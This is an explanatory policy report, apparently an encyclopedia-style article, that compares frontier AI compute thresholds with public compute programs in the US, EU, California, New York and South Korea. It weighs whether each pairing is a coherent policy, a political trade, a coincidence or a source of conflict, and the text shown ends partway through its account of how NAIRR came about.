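# Frontier compute thresholds paired with public compute programs: the United States, the European Union and later cases

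## What the paired policies are

A paired package is a compute threshold and a public compute program that one government adopts in a single instrument or as parts of one stated policy. The threshold determines which AI developers have legal duties, based on the amount of computation used to train their models. The program provides computing power to researchers and small firms that could not otherwise afford it. Since 2023 several governments have adopted such thresholds and have also set up, or at least promised, public computing power. In the United States, one presidential order of October 2023 did both. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have their own versions, some in a single law and some spread over several texts.

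Both policies start from the fact that training a leading AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on expensive chips. This expense lets regulators set a compute threshold high enough that only a few companies can afford to exceed it. It also shuts out universities, which is the problem public compute programs address.

### Counting training compute

"Compute" is a loose word. Sometimes it means hardware and sometimes it means the amount of work the hardware does. The thresholds use the second meaning: training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part. One multiplication is one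 FLOP. The order's main threshold, 10^26, is a one followed by 26 zeros. (The order also counted integer operations, presumably so that nobody could slip under the line by training in whole-number arithmetic.)

A FLOP count measures an amount of work, while the speed of chips and data centers is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the amount to the distance a car has traveled. The US order set thresholds in both units, at 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster at the second threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the first. Real training runs would take longer because they never reach that maximum.

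People who know the field still confuse total operations with operations per second. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which would be a speed. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration, correctly gives it as a total.

Deciding which operations to count is harder. Developers first pre-train a model on a large and varied body of data. They then improve it by fine-tuning it on narrower data or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to how well its answers score. When *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* appeared, there was no agreed standard for the count, and most estimates covered only the final pre-training run. The EU AI Act's count is much broader and includes every activity meant to raise the model's capabilities before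 release, even generating synthetic training data. California's count, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, and New York has the same rule. The 2023 US order did not specify which stages to count.

Whether a law applies can depend on which stages of training count toward its compute threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The usual estimate counts only pre-training, which puts the model below 10^26. California counts both stages, so the model is above the threshold there, at 1.1 × 10^26.

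### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators could have picked another trigger, such as the number of users or a score on a test of dangerous abilities. The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a safety test can't be run until the model exists. For language models that use all their parameters on every piece of text, researchers commonly estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens comes to about 10^26 FLOP.

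The US order covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potentially dangerous model, and it required them to report both planned and ongoing training. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* likewise defines frontier developers to include anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use enough computing power to cross the threshold.

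Compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found that a model's error on text it has not seen falls fairly smoothly as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Specific abilities improve less evenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Small versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Regulators can therefore use compute to make a reasonable guess about a model's general level but not about any particular skill, which is why the article recommends using the threshold only as a filter that triggers a closer look.

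A high threshold also leaves out small companies, universities and individual researchers, because runs near the frontier cost millions of dollars and usually need specialized hardware. Lawmakers therefore don't need to write an exemption for them, though New York did. California and New York add a second filter by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

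The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes only about a year and a half. With such growth, more models exceed a fixed threshold every year, and the drafters in Washington and Brussels both expected to revise theirs. The US order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and used 10^26 FLOP only until the Secretary did so. The EU gave the Commission, its executive body, the power to amend its threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

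### What happens above the line

A company that crosses any of these thresholds may continue training, but it takes on duties to report, assess risks or publish information. People sometimes call these laws restrictions on frontier AI, but the laws restrict it through these duties rather than by banning training runs.

The US order required companies to tell the federal government about their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior. California relies on publication. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes a duty to disclose how the company governs and reduces risk, and a duty to report certain safety incidents. New York borrowed most of this but requires incident reports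 within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). South Korea regulates companies' conduct more directly, requiring developers to identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life and submit their findings to the science ministry.

Two provisions come close to a prohibition. In New York, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. This condition covers training, but a company can meet it by filing and paying. In the EU, Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide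 turnover. That power applies to selling the model and does not make training it unlawful.

The threshold's legal effect also varies by jurisdiction. Under Article 51 in ai-act-law.eu's *AI Act*, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which puts it in the class of systemic-risk models with the heaviest duties. A developer can contest that by showing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model itself. South Korea's duties apply only to models that meet three tests: 10^26 FLOP or more, state-of-the-art technology, and the potential for wide and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights. A very large model that fails either of the last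 two tests could in principle fall outside the Korean duties but under California's.

### Forms of public compute

Public compute is computing power that a government funds, owns or brokers for users who could not otherwise afford it. The economic case for it, made by Nagar and Eaves (2025) in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, is that universities and nonprofits capture little of the value of the knowledge they produce, because anyone can use it. They therefore cannot raise the money for large numbers of AI chips, while the companies that rent out those chips or train models on them can.

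The oldest arrangement is a state-owned supercomputer. The US Department of Energy allocates time on its supercomputers, including Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In Europe, EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the EU and its member states, provides access to machines such as LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. Researchers apply and pay nothing, and companies can take part if they commit to publishing their results. AI factories, a newer addition, are centers built around AI supercomputers and open to start-ups and small firms as well as scientists.

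Donated capacity is cheaper for the state. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), whose pilot opened in January 2024, combines time on federal supercomputers with contributions from 26 corporate and nonprofit partners. Companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia give cloud credits, which are prepaid time on commercial data centers. The government acts mostly as a broker. Some of the donors also belong to the industry that the reporting duties were meant to cover.

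New York's Empire AI consortium gives the state's leading research universities access to shared high-performance computing. South Korea's government secured about 10,000 advanced chips and allocates them by competition. In spring 2026 it assigned 2,832 of them to 52 projects from 25 ministries, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim's *국가 인공지능 혁신의 마중물, 국가 인공지능 사업 52개 과제 선정* (2026). Officials check usage every month and can take the chips back if a project leaves them idle. Because these are government projects, small firms and academics get access mainly through spare capacity.

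California's program is the most limited of them. The California Legislature's *SB 53* provides for a consortium to design a framework for a public cluster, CalCompute, and to report by January 1, 2027, but it does not create the cluster itself. Even the consortium's work depends on the legislature appropriating money.

### The five cases

| Case | Date | Threshold | Main duties above it | Public compute program | Both halves in one text? |
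|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Executive Order 14110 | October 30, 2023; revoked January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | NAIRR pilot | Yes |
| European Union, AI Act | Adopted June 2024; enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents | EuroHPC AI factories | No, two regulations |
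| California, SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025; in effect since January 1, 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | CalCompute (planned) | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, file a disclosure statement | Empire AI | No |
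| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Promulgated January 21, 2025; in effect since January 22, 2026 | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus two further tests | Manage risks, report incidents | State support for AI data centers; government chip pool | Yes, though a decree sets the number |

South Korea is the clearest yes in the last column. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* explains that Article 32 of the act contains the safety duties and Article 25 the support for data centers, which small and medium-sized firms are supposed to be able to use. The International Trade Administration describes the government as "pairing regulation with industrial support".

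The EU's measures are not a single policy in legal form, but in substance they narrowly qualify as one stated policy. The AI factories came through an amendment to the EuroHPC regulation, which is a separate law from the AI Act. But the European Commission's *Commission launches AI innovation package to support Artificial Intelligence startups and SMEs* (2024) introduced them as a follow-up to the political agreement on the AI Act about seven weeks earlier, and the same package set up the AI Office, which supervises the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

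New York is the doubtful case. It has both policies, but the RAISE Act barely connects them. The final text mentions the Empire AI consortium once, in the list of bodies to which the act does not apply, and that exemption gives the consortium no money or machines. However, a comparison table in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists the act as supporting Empire AI, which makes it sound much like the California law.

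A shared text does not prove a bargain either. Legislators bundle measures for many reasons, and a real deal can span two separate laws. In a political exchange in the strict sense, one side accepts a measure it dislikes because it gets another in return. One half of a pair can also end while the other continues. President Trump revoked the US order on taking office, but Nagar and Eaves still described NAIRR as a working pilot that August. The five cases therefore raise two questions: did anyone trade one half for the other, and how did each half fare once it was in place?

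## Four views of the pairing

A government that adopts both a compute threshold and a public compute program may intend them as two parts of one policy. It may instead have struck a deal, offering public computing resources in exchange for acceptance of the rules. Or the pairing may be a coincidence, with both measures ready at the same time. These three views are rival explanations of why the pair exists. The fourth view, that the measures work against each other, concerns their effects and could be true alongside any of the other three.

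Hardly anyone has written about pairing compute thresholds with public compute programs. The arguments for each view come mostly from people writing about one or the other, and nobody seems to have made these arguments about several of the five jurisdictions.

### One coherent policy

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for treating the two halves of the pairing as one policy. The paper, by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford and several universities, starts from the physical nature of AI chips. A cluster of thousands of chips is hard to hide because it uses so much power. A government can keep chips away from someone, which it can hardly do with data or a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and the work they do, and very few companies make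 them. The paper argues that these properties give governments three capacities: visibility (knowing who is building advanced AI), allocation (influencing which systems get built, when and by whom) and enforcement (responding when someone breaks the rules).

Both halves of the pair fit this scheme. The reporting duties in the 2023 US order are an example of visibility, and the paper's standard example of allocation is the distribution of time on government supercomputers through NAIRR. Enforcement is the least developed of the three, with ideas that include physical limits on how many chips can work together and a rule that several parties must approve a risky training run. The authors disagree about which of these mechanisms would be desirable.

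Almost anything a government does with chips would fit this scheme, so the fact that both measures fit it is weak evidence that they belong together. But Sastry and colleagues also describe how the capacities can support each other. Reports from developers help officials see whether their allocations are having the intended effect, and a government can withhold computing time from someone who breaks the rules. South Korea already takes chips back from projects that leave them idle. Doing the same to projects that ignore safety rules would require only a small administrative change.

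Their more ambitious idea is to use public compute to develop defenses. As algorithms and hardware improve, dangerous capabilities will become affordable to people no regulator is watching. A government could prepare by giving cybersecurity and biosecurity projects priority for computing time, so that defenses are ready before the threats arrive. The threshold would then help officials monitor the frontier, while public compute would help develop protection against capabilities that spread beyond it. California has come closest to putting this idea in writing. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes CalCompute's purpose as supporting "AI research and safety testing".

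Two of the nineteen authors, Heim and Anderljung, had already proposed a design that combined the two halves of the pairing in June 2022, sixteen months before the US order. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung 2022), they advised the task force planning NAIRR to give researchers guarded access to large models that others had already trained. Researchers would send queries through an application programming interface (API), a connection to a model running on someone else's computers, and could pay for them from their NAIRR budgets. NAIRR would host some models itself and encourage companies to open up theirs.

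The case for this was partly financial. Heim and Anderljung put the cost of training PaLM, a leading Google language model of the time, at $9 million to $23 million. A published study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had probably needed less than $100 of computing. By these figures, the money spent training PaLM would fund at least 90,000 such studies. An API also lets outsiders examine a powerful model without getting a copy they could alter or misuse. NAIRR would watch for suspicious activity, and researchers would have to apply separately for access to the riskiest models.

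The same comment proposed that NAIRR require more safety work from projects that received more computing. A small project would describe its plans, sign a code of conduct and accept occasional spot checks. A very large one might have to follow the federal government's risk management framework, undergo outside audits or red-team tests, and release its model only through a monitored API. Heim and Anderljung suggested setting the tiers as fractions of the compute used to train the best existing models. This would create compute thresholds within a public compute program, and it is a clear example of how the two policies could fit together.

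Politicians have offered looser versions of this view. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt at a threshold law, in February 2024. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development* presented the safety duties and CalCompute as parts of one plan. Start-ups with less powerful models would be exempt from the duties and could use the public cluster. The bill's findings put avoiding "the most severe risks" and giving academics and start-ups access to compute in a single sentence about the state's role. In Europe, the Commission tied the AI factories to the AI Act when it announced them, and US trade officials have described South Korea's law in similar terms. Nobody seems to have argued for this view in New York.

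The pairing relies on the high cost of training to separate the companies that need watching from the researchers who need help. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimated that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, and for a run of 10^25 about $7 million. These estimates are optimistic and leave out salaries and failed experiments, but even so they are far more than most university departments can afford. If training compute is a poor indicator of danger, however, this division has no safety rationale.

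#### Is compute a good enough measure of risk?

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argued that compute thresholds are a poor governance strategy. Hooker then headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that builds language models. Much of the essay's evidence concerns small models that outperform larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many. On one public leaderboard, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model at the time. Cleaner data, better training methods and extra computation at the moment of answering had all raised performance without a matching rise in training compute.

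Hooker also pointed out that some harms, such as toxic output and the leaking of memorized personal data, grow with model size but already appear far below 10^25 FLOP. She added that neither the United States nor the European Union had justified choosing its threshold over a higher or lower one. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on the essay, added that thresholds could draw safety staff away from existing risks.

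The model comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare parameter counts, and training compute also depends on the amount of training text. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a larger one trained on little. Even if small models beat many large ones, the very best models may still be those that used the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the frontier language models have consistently been those with the most training compute.

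Heim and Koessler, who answered Hooker by name, conceded that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. Training compute correlates with a model's error rate, the error rate with its capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each of these links is loose. They still defended thresholds as a first filter. A regulator can tolerate a crude measure if crossing the threshold triggers only light, provisional duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The safeguards the developer needs should then depend on the test results rather than the FLOP count. EU law already treats large online platforms this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users must assess its systemic risks, although reaching that number does not in itself make it dangerous. Capability tests and risk estimates would be better measures, but they come too late for a first filter.

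This answer works well for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers face only some delay and paperwork. It does much less about dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody takes the closer look at them. The pairing depends on how well models below the threshold are handled, since public compute is meant for people who stay well under it.

Since 2024 the problem has grown. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, pointed out that none of the main threshold regimes counts inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. A developer can now raise a model's abilities by letting it reason at length or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that spends more on each answer. Ansari still considered thresholds a useful and even necessary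 first screen, though an insufficient one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a rough measure that counts both kinds of computation:

capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

where a and b are weights that somebody would have to estimate. Under a measure like this, a university group with a modest model and a generous allocation of computing time would rank higher than its training total suggests. The tiers in Heim and Anderljung's proposal would handle that case better than any of the five laws, because they depend on all the computing a project receives, whatever it is for.

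Falling prices are a slower threat. Heim and Koessler cited an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the price of a run falls tenfold in about seven years, so their $70 million run would cost $7 million around 2031. A threshold that stayed at 10^26 would gradually come to cover organizations that nobody meant to regulate, including some that public programs are supposed to help.

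Hooker proposed two remedies that would affect the pairing in opposite ways. One was a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to a percentile of newly released models. If it were based on compute, it would rise with the frontier and the duties would still not apply to universities. The other was an index combining several measures, which could catch a small but capable model trained on a public machine. A government that adopted the index could no longer assume that the people it helps are different from the people it regulates.

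The one-policy view is persuasive as a design. Heim and Anderljung showed how the pieces could fit together, and the filter argument counters the claim that the threshold is useless. But this doesn't show that any government built the connecting parts, and a law that contains both a compute threshold and a public compute program doesn't necessarily have them.

### A political exchange

People use the word "compromise" for much weaker things than a political exchange in the strict sense, so it helps to spell out what a trade requires:

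- **An opponent able to block the measure.** This could be a governor with a veto, a group of legislators whose votes the bill needs, or a member state. Nobody has to pay an opponent who can only complain.
- **A concession that this opponent asked for.** A benefit for somebody else doesn't count, even if it makes the whole package more popular.
- **Matching timing.** The concession should come after the opposition forms and before it softens.
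- **Terms that tie the halves together.** If one side could take its half and drop the other, the agreement would be worth little to its partner. The tie can be legal, such as a clause that suspends one half if the other fails, or it can be a shared vote on a single text.

California offers the best evidence for this view. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Silicon Valley's lobbyists had made the bill their main target, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which, like SB 1047, contained both safety duties and CalCompute. He praised it for striking a balance between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive.

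Some people also had preferences that would have made a trade possible. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an issue of the newsletter Hyperdimensional, called thresholds a poor tool for policymakers. *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, another issue, urged the government to spend less effort instructing developers and more on building things. A legislator with those opinions might well put up with a threshold in return for a public cluster.

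The Economic Security Project (2024), an advocacy group concerned with economic inequality, promoted SB 1047 for its public cluster as well as its safety standards. When SB 53 became law, the group's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) listed CalCompute ahead of the transparency rules. The group supported a safety bill and got a computing program from it, which makes it look rather like a party to a bargain.

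But the group supported both halves and gave up nothing it is known to have wanted, which makes it a member of a coalition rather than a party to a trade. The larger difficulty is that SB 1047 already included a public cluster, CalCompute, when Newsom vetoed it, so offering one was not enough to secure his signature.

The duties changed most between the two bills. SB 53's sponsors also narrowed the bill as it moved through the legislature, "to address opposition concerns", according to the California State Assembly's analysis. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue level for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust certain definitions by regulation. None of the concessions listed in the analysis added public compute.

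The timing also doesn't fit the view that public compute was offered to make a threshold acceptable, since the threshold would then be expected to come first. In January 2025, a commentary in CalMatters (2025) urged lawmakers not to let CalCompute die with the vetoed bill, so its supporters saw no need to wait for the safety duties. That April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described a bill made up of CalCompute and protections for whistleblowers. The duty to publish a safety framework came later.

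More generally, public compute may not compensate developers for the duties a threshold imposes, because those duties fall on a few rich developers while the machines go to universities and small firms. A company with its own data centers gains little from a public cluster and may even see it as help for future rivals. Cloud companies are a partial exception, since a government may buy capacity from them or give them credit for donating it. Start-ups that oppose a threshold because they expect to cross it one day are another. But a trade would need to offer something else to the developers with the most to lose.

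In Washington, federal duties for large AI developers have been paired with preemption, a federal ban on state AI rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. The bill would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, as Law360 reported in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Critics of regulation do ask for such relief from state law. Londono (2026) insisted in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute about a different federal proposal, that a national framework must override state law to do any good. A safety group complained that the House plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan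 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The draft comes much closer to the strict definition than anything in SB 53. It gives some idea of what evidence of a trade between public compute and a threshold should look like, though it doesn't prove that no such trade ever happened. Nobody seems to have claimed such a trade in New York or South Korea. For the 2023 US order and the EU's measures, whether there was a trade depends on who held a veto and what they asked for during the drafting.

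### A coincidence of drafting

Perhaps nobody planned the combination. Each half may have had its own origin, legal basis, budget and officials, and the two appeared in the same document, or at about the same time, because governments were suddenly expected to do something about AI. Few people openly defend this view, probably because it is the default explanation when nobody can show that there was a plan or a deal.

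The separate histories are easy to trace in the United States. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) described a compute divide in which expensive computing gave elite institutions an advantage and discouraged academics from some kinds of AI research. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, says it campaigned that same year for a "National Research Cloud" with 22 leading computer science universities and a bipartisan group of lawmakers. On January 1, 2021, Congress used the annual defense bill to authorize a task force to plan it. The National Science Foundation (NSF) dates the start of the NAIRR Task Force's work to June 2021, more than two years before the executive order. The stated aim was fair access to research and did not include a compute threshold.

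The threshold came from a different group. Heim and Koessler's 2024 survey of the field found only a few papers that proposed using training compute to trigger regulation, mainly by researchers worried about severe risks. One section of the finished order covered security and safety reporting, and the rest covered many other subjects. An order that broad could include both ideas without anyone having compared them. The funding and the officials were also separate. The science agencies ran the NAIRR pilot, while the Commerce Department was responsible for the technical definition of the threshold.

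Europe has a similar history. EuroHPC was buying supercomputers before the AI Act existed. Nagar and Eaves put its budget at about 7 billion euros for 2021 to 2027, a period that began more than three years before the Act became law. New York fits this view best, because the RAISE Act barely connects the compute threshold to the public compute program.

Broad bills still include whatever provisions are ready. The Obernolte-Trahan draft looks very much like a trade, but it would also write existing federal programs into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Those programs may have nothing to do with the bargain over state laws. A single bill can therefore contain both a deal and unrelated provisions, and a reader who sees only the final text can't easily tell them apart.

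California is the hardest case for this view, because Senator Scott Wiener put both a compute threshold and a public compute program into two successive bills and defended them together. In 2025 his office described CalCompute, the public compute program, as part of "an industrial policy for AI", alongside the safety rules. The two American groups also overlapped somewhat, since Heim and Anderljung had advised the NAIRR planners before either worked on the better-known papers about thresholds.

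Separate origins also don't explain why someone decided to put the threshold and the compute program into one text or announce them together. Politicians often want to sound helpful as well as strict, and that may be the only reason for the pairing in several of these cases. The pairing would then be deliberate, but not a considered policy.

### A conflict

Two groups of critics think one half of the pairing undermines the purpose of the other. Safety critics fear that too many people will be able to build dangerous AI, while equity critics fear that a few companies will control all AI.

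#### More actors near dangerous capability

The safety argument is that a public cluster increases the number of groups able to train capable models, and that the threshold was designed to exempt those groups. Progress in algorithms makes this worse. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms contribute as much as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a result that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^25 in about two and a half years. A public machine could become able to produce risky models without any new hardware.

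The problem is more acute for specialized models. The US order set a lower threshold for biological models because even a fairly small one might be dangerous, and biology departments are among the users that public programs hope to attract.

Supporters of broader access have stated the worry most clearly. Sastry and colleagues expected the great majority of academics and nonprofits to use subsidized computing well. But they noted that poorly supervised science funding in other fields has paid for research that was unethical or far too risky, and concluded that subsidized computing still needs oversight. Nobody seems to have campaigned against NAIRR, the AI factories or the state programs for this reason.

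One reply is that a government has more control over its own machines than over most of the market. It reads an application before granting time, can set conditions, and can end the project. A researcher who rents the same chips from a cloud company may face no such review. Providing compute through a public program could therefore mean more supervision than leaving researchers to find it elsewhere. Under the API proposal, many researchers who want to study advanced models would not even need to train one. A last reply is that a typical project isn't near the frontier if it gets a tiny fraction of the compute behind a frontier model.

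These replies are reasonably convincing for large general models. They are weaker for biology, where model size matters less, and they depend on officials knowing what their users are doing. One unanswered research question in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) is how to ensure that researchers use public compute for the purpose they stated. Until someone answers it, programs have to rely on application forms, spot checks and users' honesty.

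#### The same companies on both sides

Equity critics objected earlier. In October 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, urged the NAIRR Task Force to reconsider the whole idea. They argued that the only realistic way to supply the computing was to license it from the large technology companies that already dominated AI, so a program to "democratize" research would pay those companies, train scientists on their tools and strengthen their position. FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech* reported their call for a pause.

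The institutes quoted NAIRR's own supporters to argue against it. John Etchemendy, a director of Stanford HAI, had told *Science* that it would be a mistake for the government to build its own facility, because it would be out of date within a few years and commercial cloud providers were doing the innovating. The institutes wanted the money to go instead to research fellowships, fields such as law and anthropology, and people whom AI systems had harmed.

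Two years before the first threshold, the critics predicted that NAIRR would make it harder to hold these companies in check through regulation. They were thinking of the industry's power in general. Applied to the later packages, their point would be that depending on a company's donated credits may make a government hesitate to regulate it firmly and researchers hesitate to criticize it.

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of AI Now, repeated the doubts after the pilot opened, in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). For Europe, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which computing power leads to better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more computing power. Researchers may be formally free yet unable to investigate the systems that matter without depending on the firms they want to evaluate.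 A compute threshold does nothing to break this cycle, because it makes a company publish, test and report but leaves it with its chips and customers.

Supporters of public compute answer that without it, noncommercial research would depend even more on the companies' goodwill. *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, an opinion article published in The Hill while the task force was at work, compared a national research cloud to a particle collider, a shared instrument for basic science that no single university could afford. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, treat access to large-scale compute as one of the main factors deciding who can take part in AI development.

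The 2021 prediction was partly wrong. Corporate donations supply only part of the NAIRR pilot's capacity, and EuroHPC's machines belong to public bodies. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the EuroHPC arrangement, with national centers under a coordinating European body, the clearest existing example of layered public management of compute. It classes NAIRR as public provision, which falls short of a commons governed by its users. Public ownership of the machines shifts dependence from the companies that train models to the companies that make hardware, because the public machines mostly need chips from the same few suppliers as everyone else. This shift is an improvement for the purpose of regulating models.

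Defenders of thresholds can fairly reply that breaking up concentrated markets is a job for competition law. A high threshold can avoid making concentration worse by sparing small challengers the cost of compliance. There is also some evidence that both sides overrate computing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* cites a survey in which most academic researchers did not see it as their main constraint, although other studies found that unequal access keeps academics out of frontier research in particular.

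The equity argument also gives a reason to see the pairing as one coherent policy. If developers above the threshold must publish how they manage risk, outsiders need the means to check what they publish. Public compute could supply those means, as long as outsiders don't have to borrow them from the company they are checking.

### Telling the views apart

If the threshold and the public compute program are parts of one coherent policy, the way they operate should show it. Larger public allocations would get stricter review, for example, or computing time would be reserved for testing models above the threshold, or one official would be responsible for both. Speeches about balancing safety and innovation are poor evidence of a single policy, because politicians would give the same speeches if the pairing were a political deal or a coincidence.

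The best evidence for a trade would be that someone with a veto asked for public compute during the negotiations, received it, and then stopped resisting the threshold. Drafts, amendments and statements from the time can show this better than recollections. If the opponent's objections disappeared when the duties got weaker, as in California, then the weaker duties were the concession.

NAIRR continued after President Trump revoked the order that contained the threshold. That fits well with the view that the program and the threshold had separate origins, and it counts against the view that they were a bargain with binding terms. It is less damaging to the one-policy view, because a new government can keep the part of a coherent plan that it likes. To tell a plan from a coincidence, one has to ask whether the size, eligibility rules or conditions for users of either one changed because the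 other existed.

Conflict would show up in results, but the safety and equity versions need different evidence. Strong evidence for the safety version would be a subsidized project that reached a dangerous capability below the threshold without anyone reviewing it. Many new users on public machines would not be enough. Testing the equity version would mean tracing money and chips to see how much of a public program's capacity comes from companies with duties above the threshold, and checking whether researchers who rely on that capacity can still publish unwelcome findings about those companies.

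## Whether a trade was made in Washington and Brussels

The US order of October 2023 needed only the president's signature. The EU's AI Act needed a majority in the European Parliament and the agreement of most member states, so many more people in Brussels than in Washington could have demanded public compute in return for accepting a threshold. The published accounts don't describe anyone making that demand in either place. It seems more plausible in Brussels, though, because the Commission proposed its AI factories nine days before the governments' decisive vote on the Act.

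### How NAIRR reached the order

NAIRR began as a request from universities. Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, the directors of Stanford HAI, called for it in late 2019. The following March they wrote that it could be "one of the most strategic research investments the federal government has ever made" (VentureBeat, 2020). The heads of the 22 universities in Stanford's campaign then wrote to Congress and the president to ask for a task force. They worried about access to key datasets as well as the cost of training, according to *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

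More than 20 companies, institutions and organizations also supported the research cloud, according to The Washington Times (2020). Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, had introduced the bill. Amazon's cloud business, Google and Mozilla backed it, as did OpenAI, according to Synced (2020). Three years later, Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named Google and OpenAI among the companies that would have to report under the new order.

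So at least two companies that expected duties above the threshold had once asked for NAIRR. This is the best evidence for a trade in the American case. Google, which rents out computing power, could also hope for business from the program. But the companies gave their support in the summer of 2020, when the bill imposed no obligations on them in return. They would presumably have welcomed NAIRR in 2023 as well, though welcoming it is very different from demanding it in exchange for accepting a reporting duty.

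Congress ordered a study instead of creating the computing cloud that supporters wanted. The provision, now the *National AI Research Resource Task Force* section of the U.S. Code, required the director of the NSF to set up a task force in coordination with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The task force had to investigate whether a national resource was feasible and advisable, and propose a roadmap for it.

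In its final report, the NAIRR Task Force (2023) argued that shared computing could open up progress in every scientific field. It singled out critical areas including AI auditing, testing, bias reduction, and AI safety. NAIRR's planners therefore had safety research in mind before the order existed. This only weakly supports the view that public compute and the threshold belong to one policy, because the planners expected nearly every kind of science to benefit.

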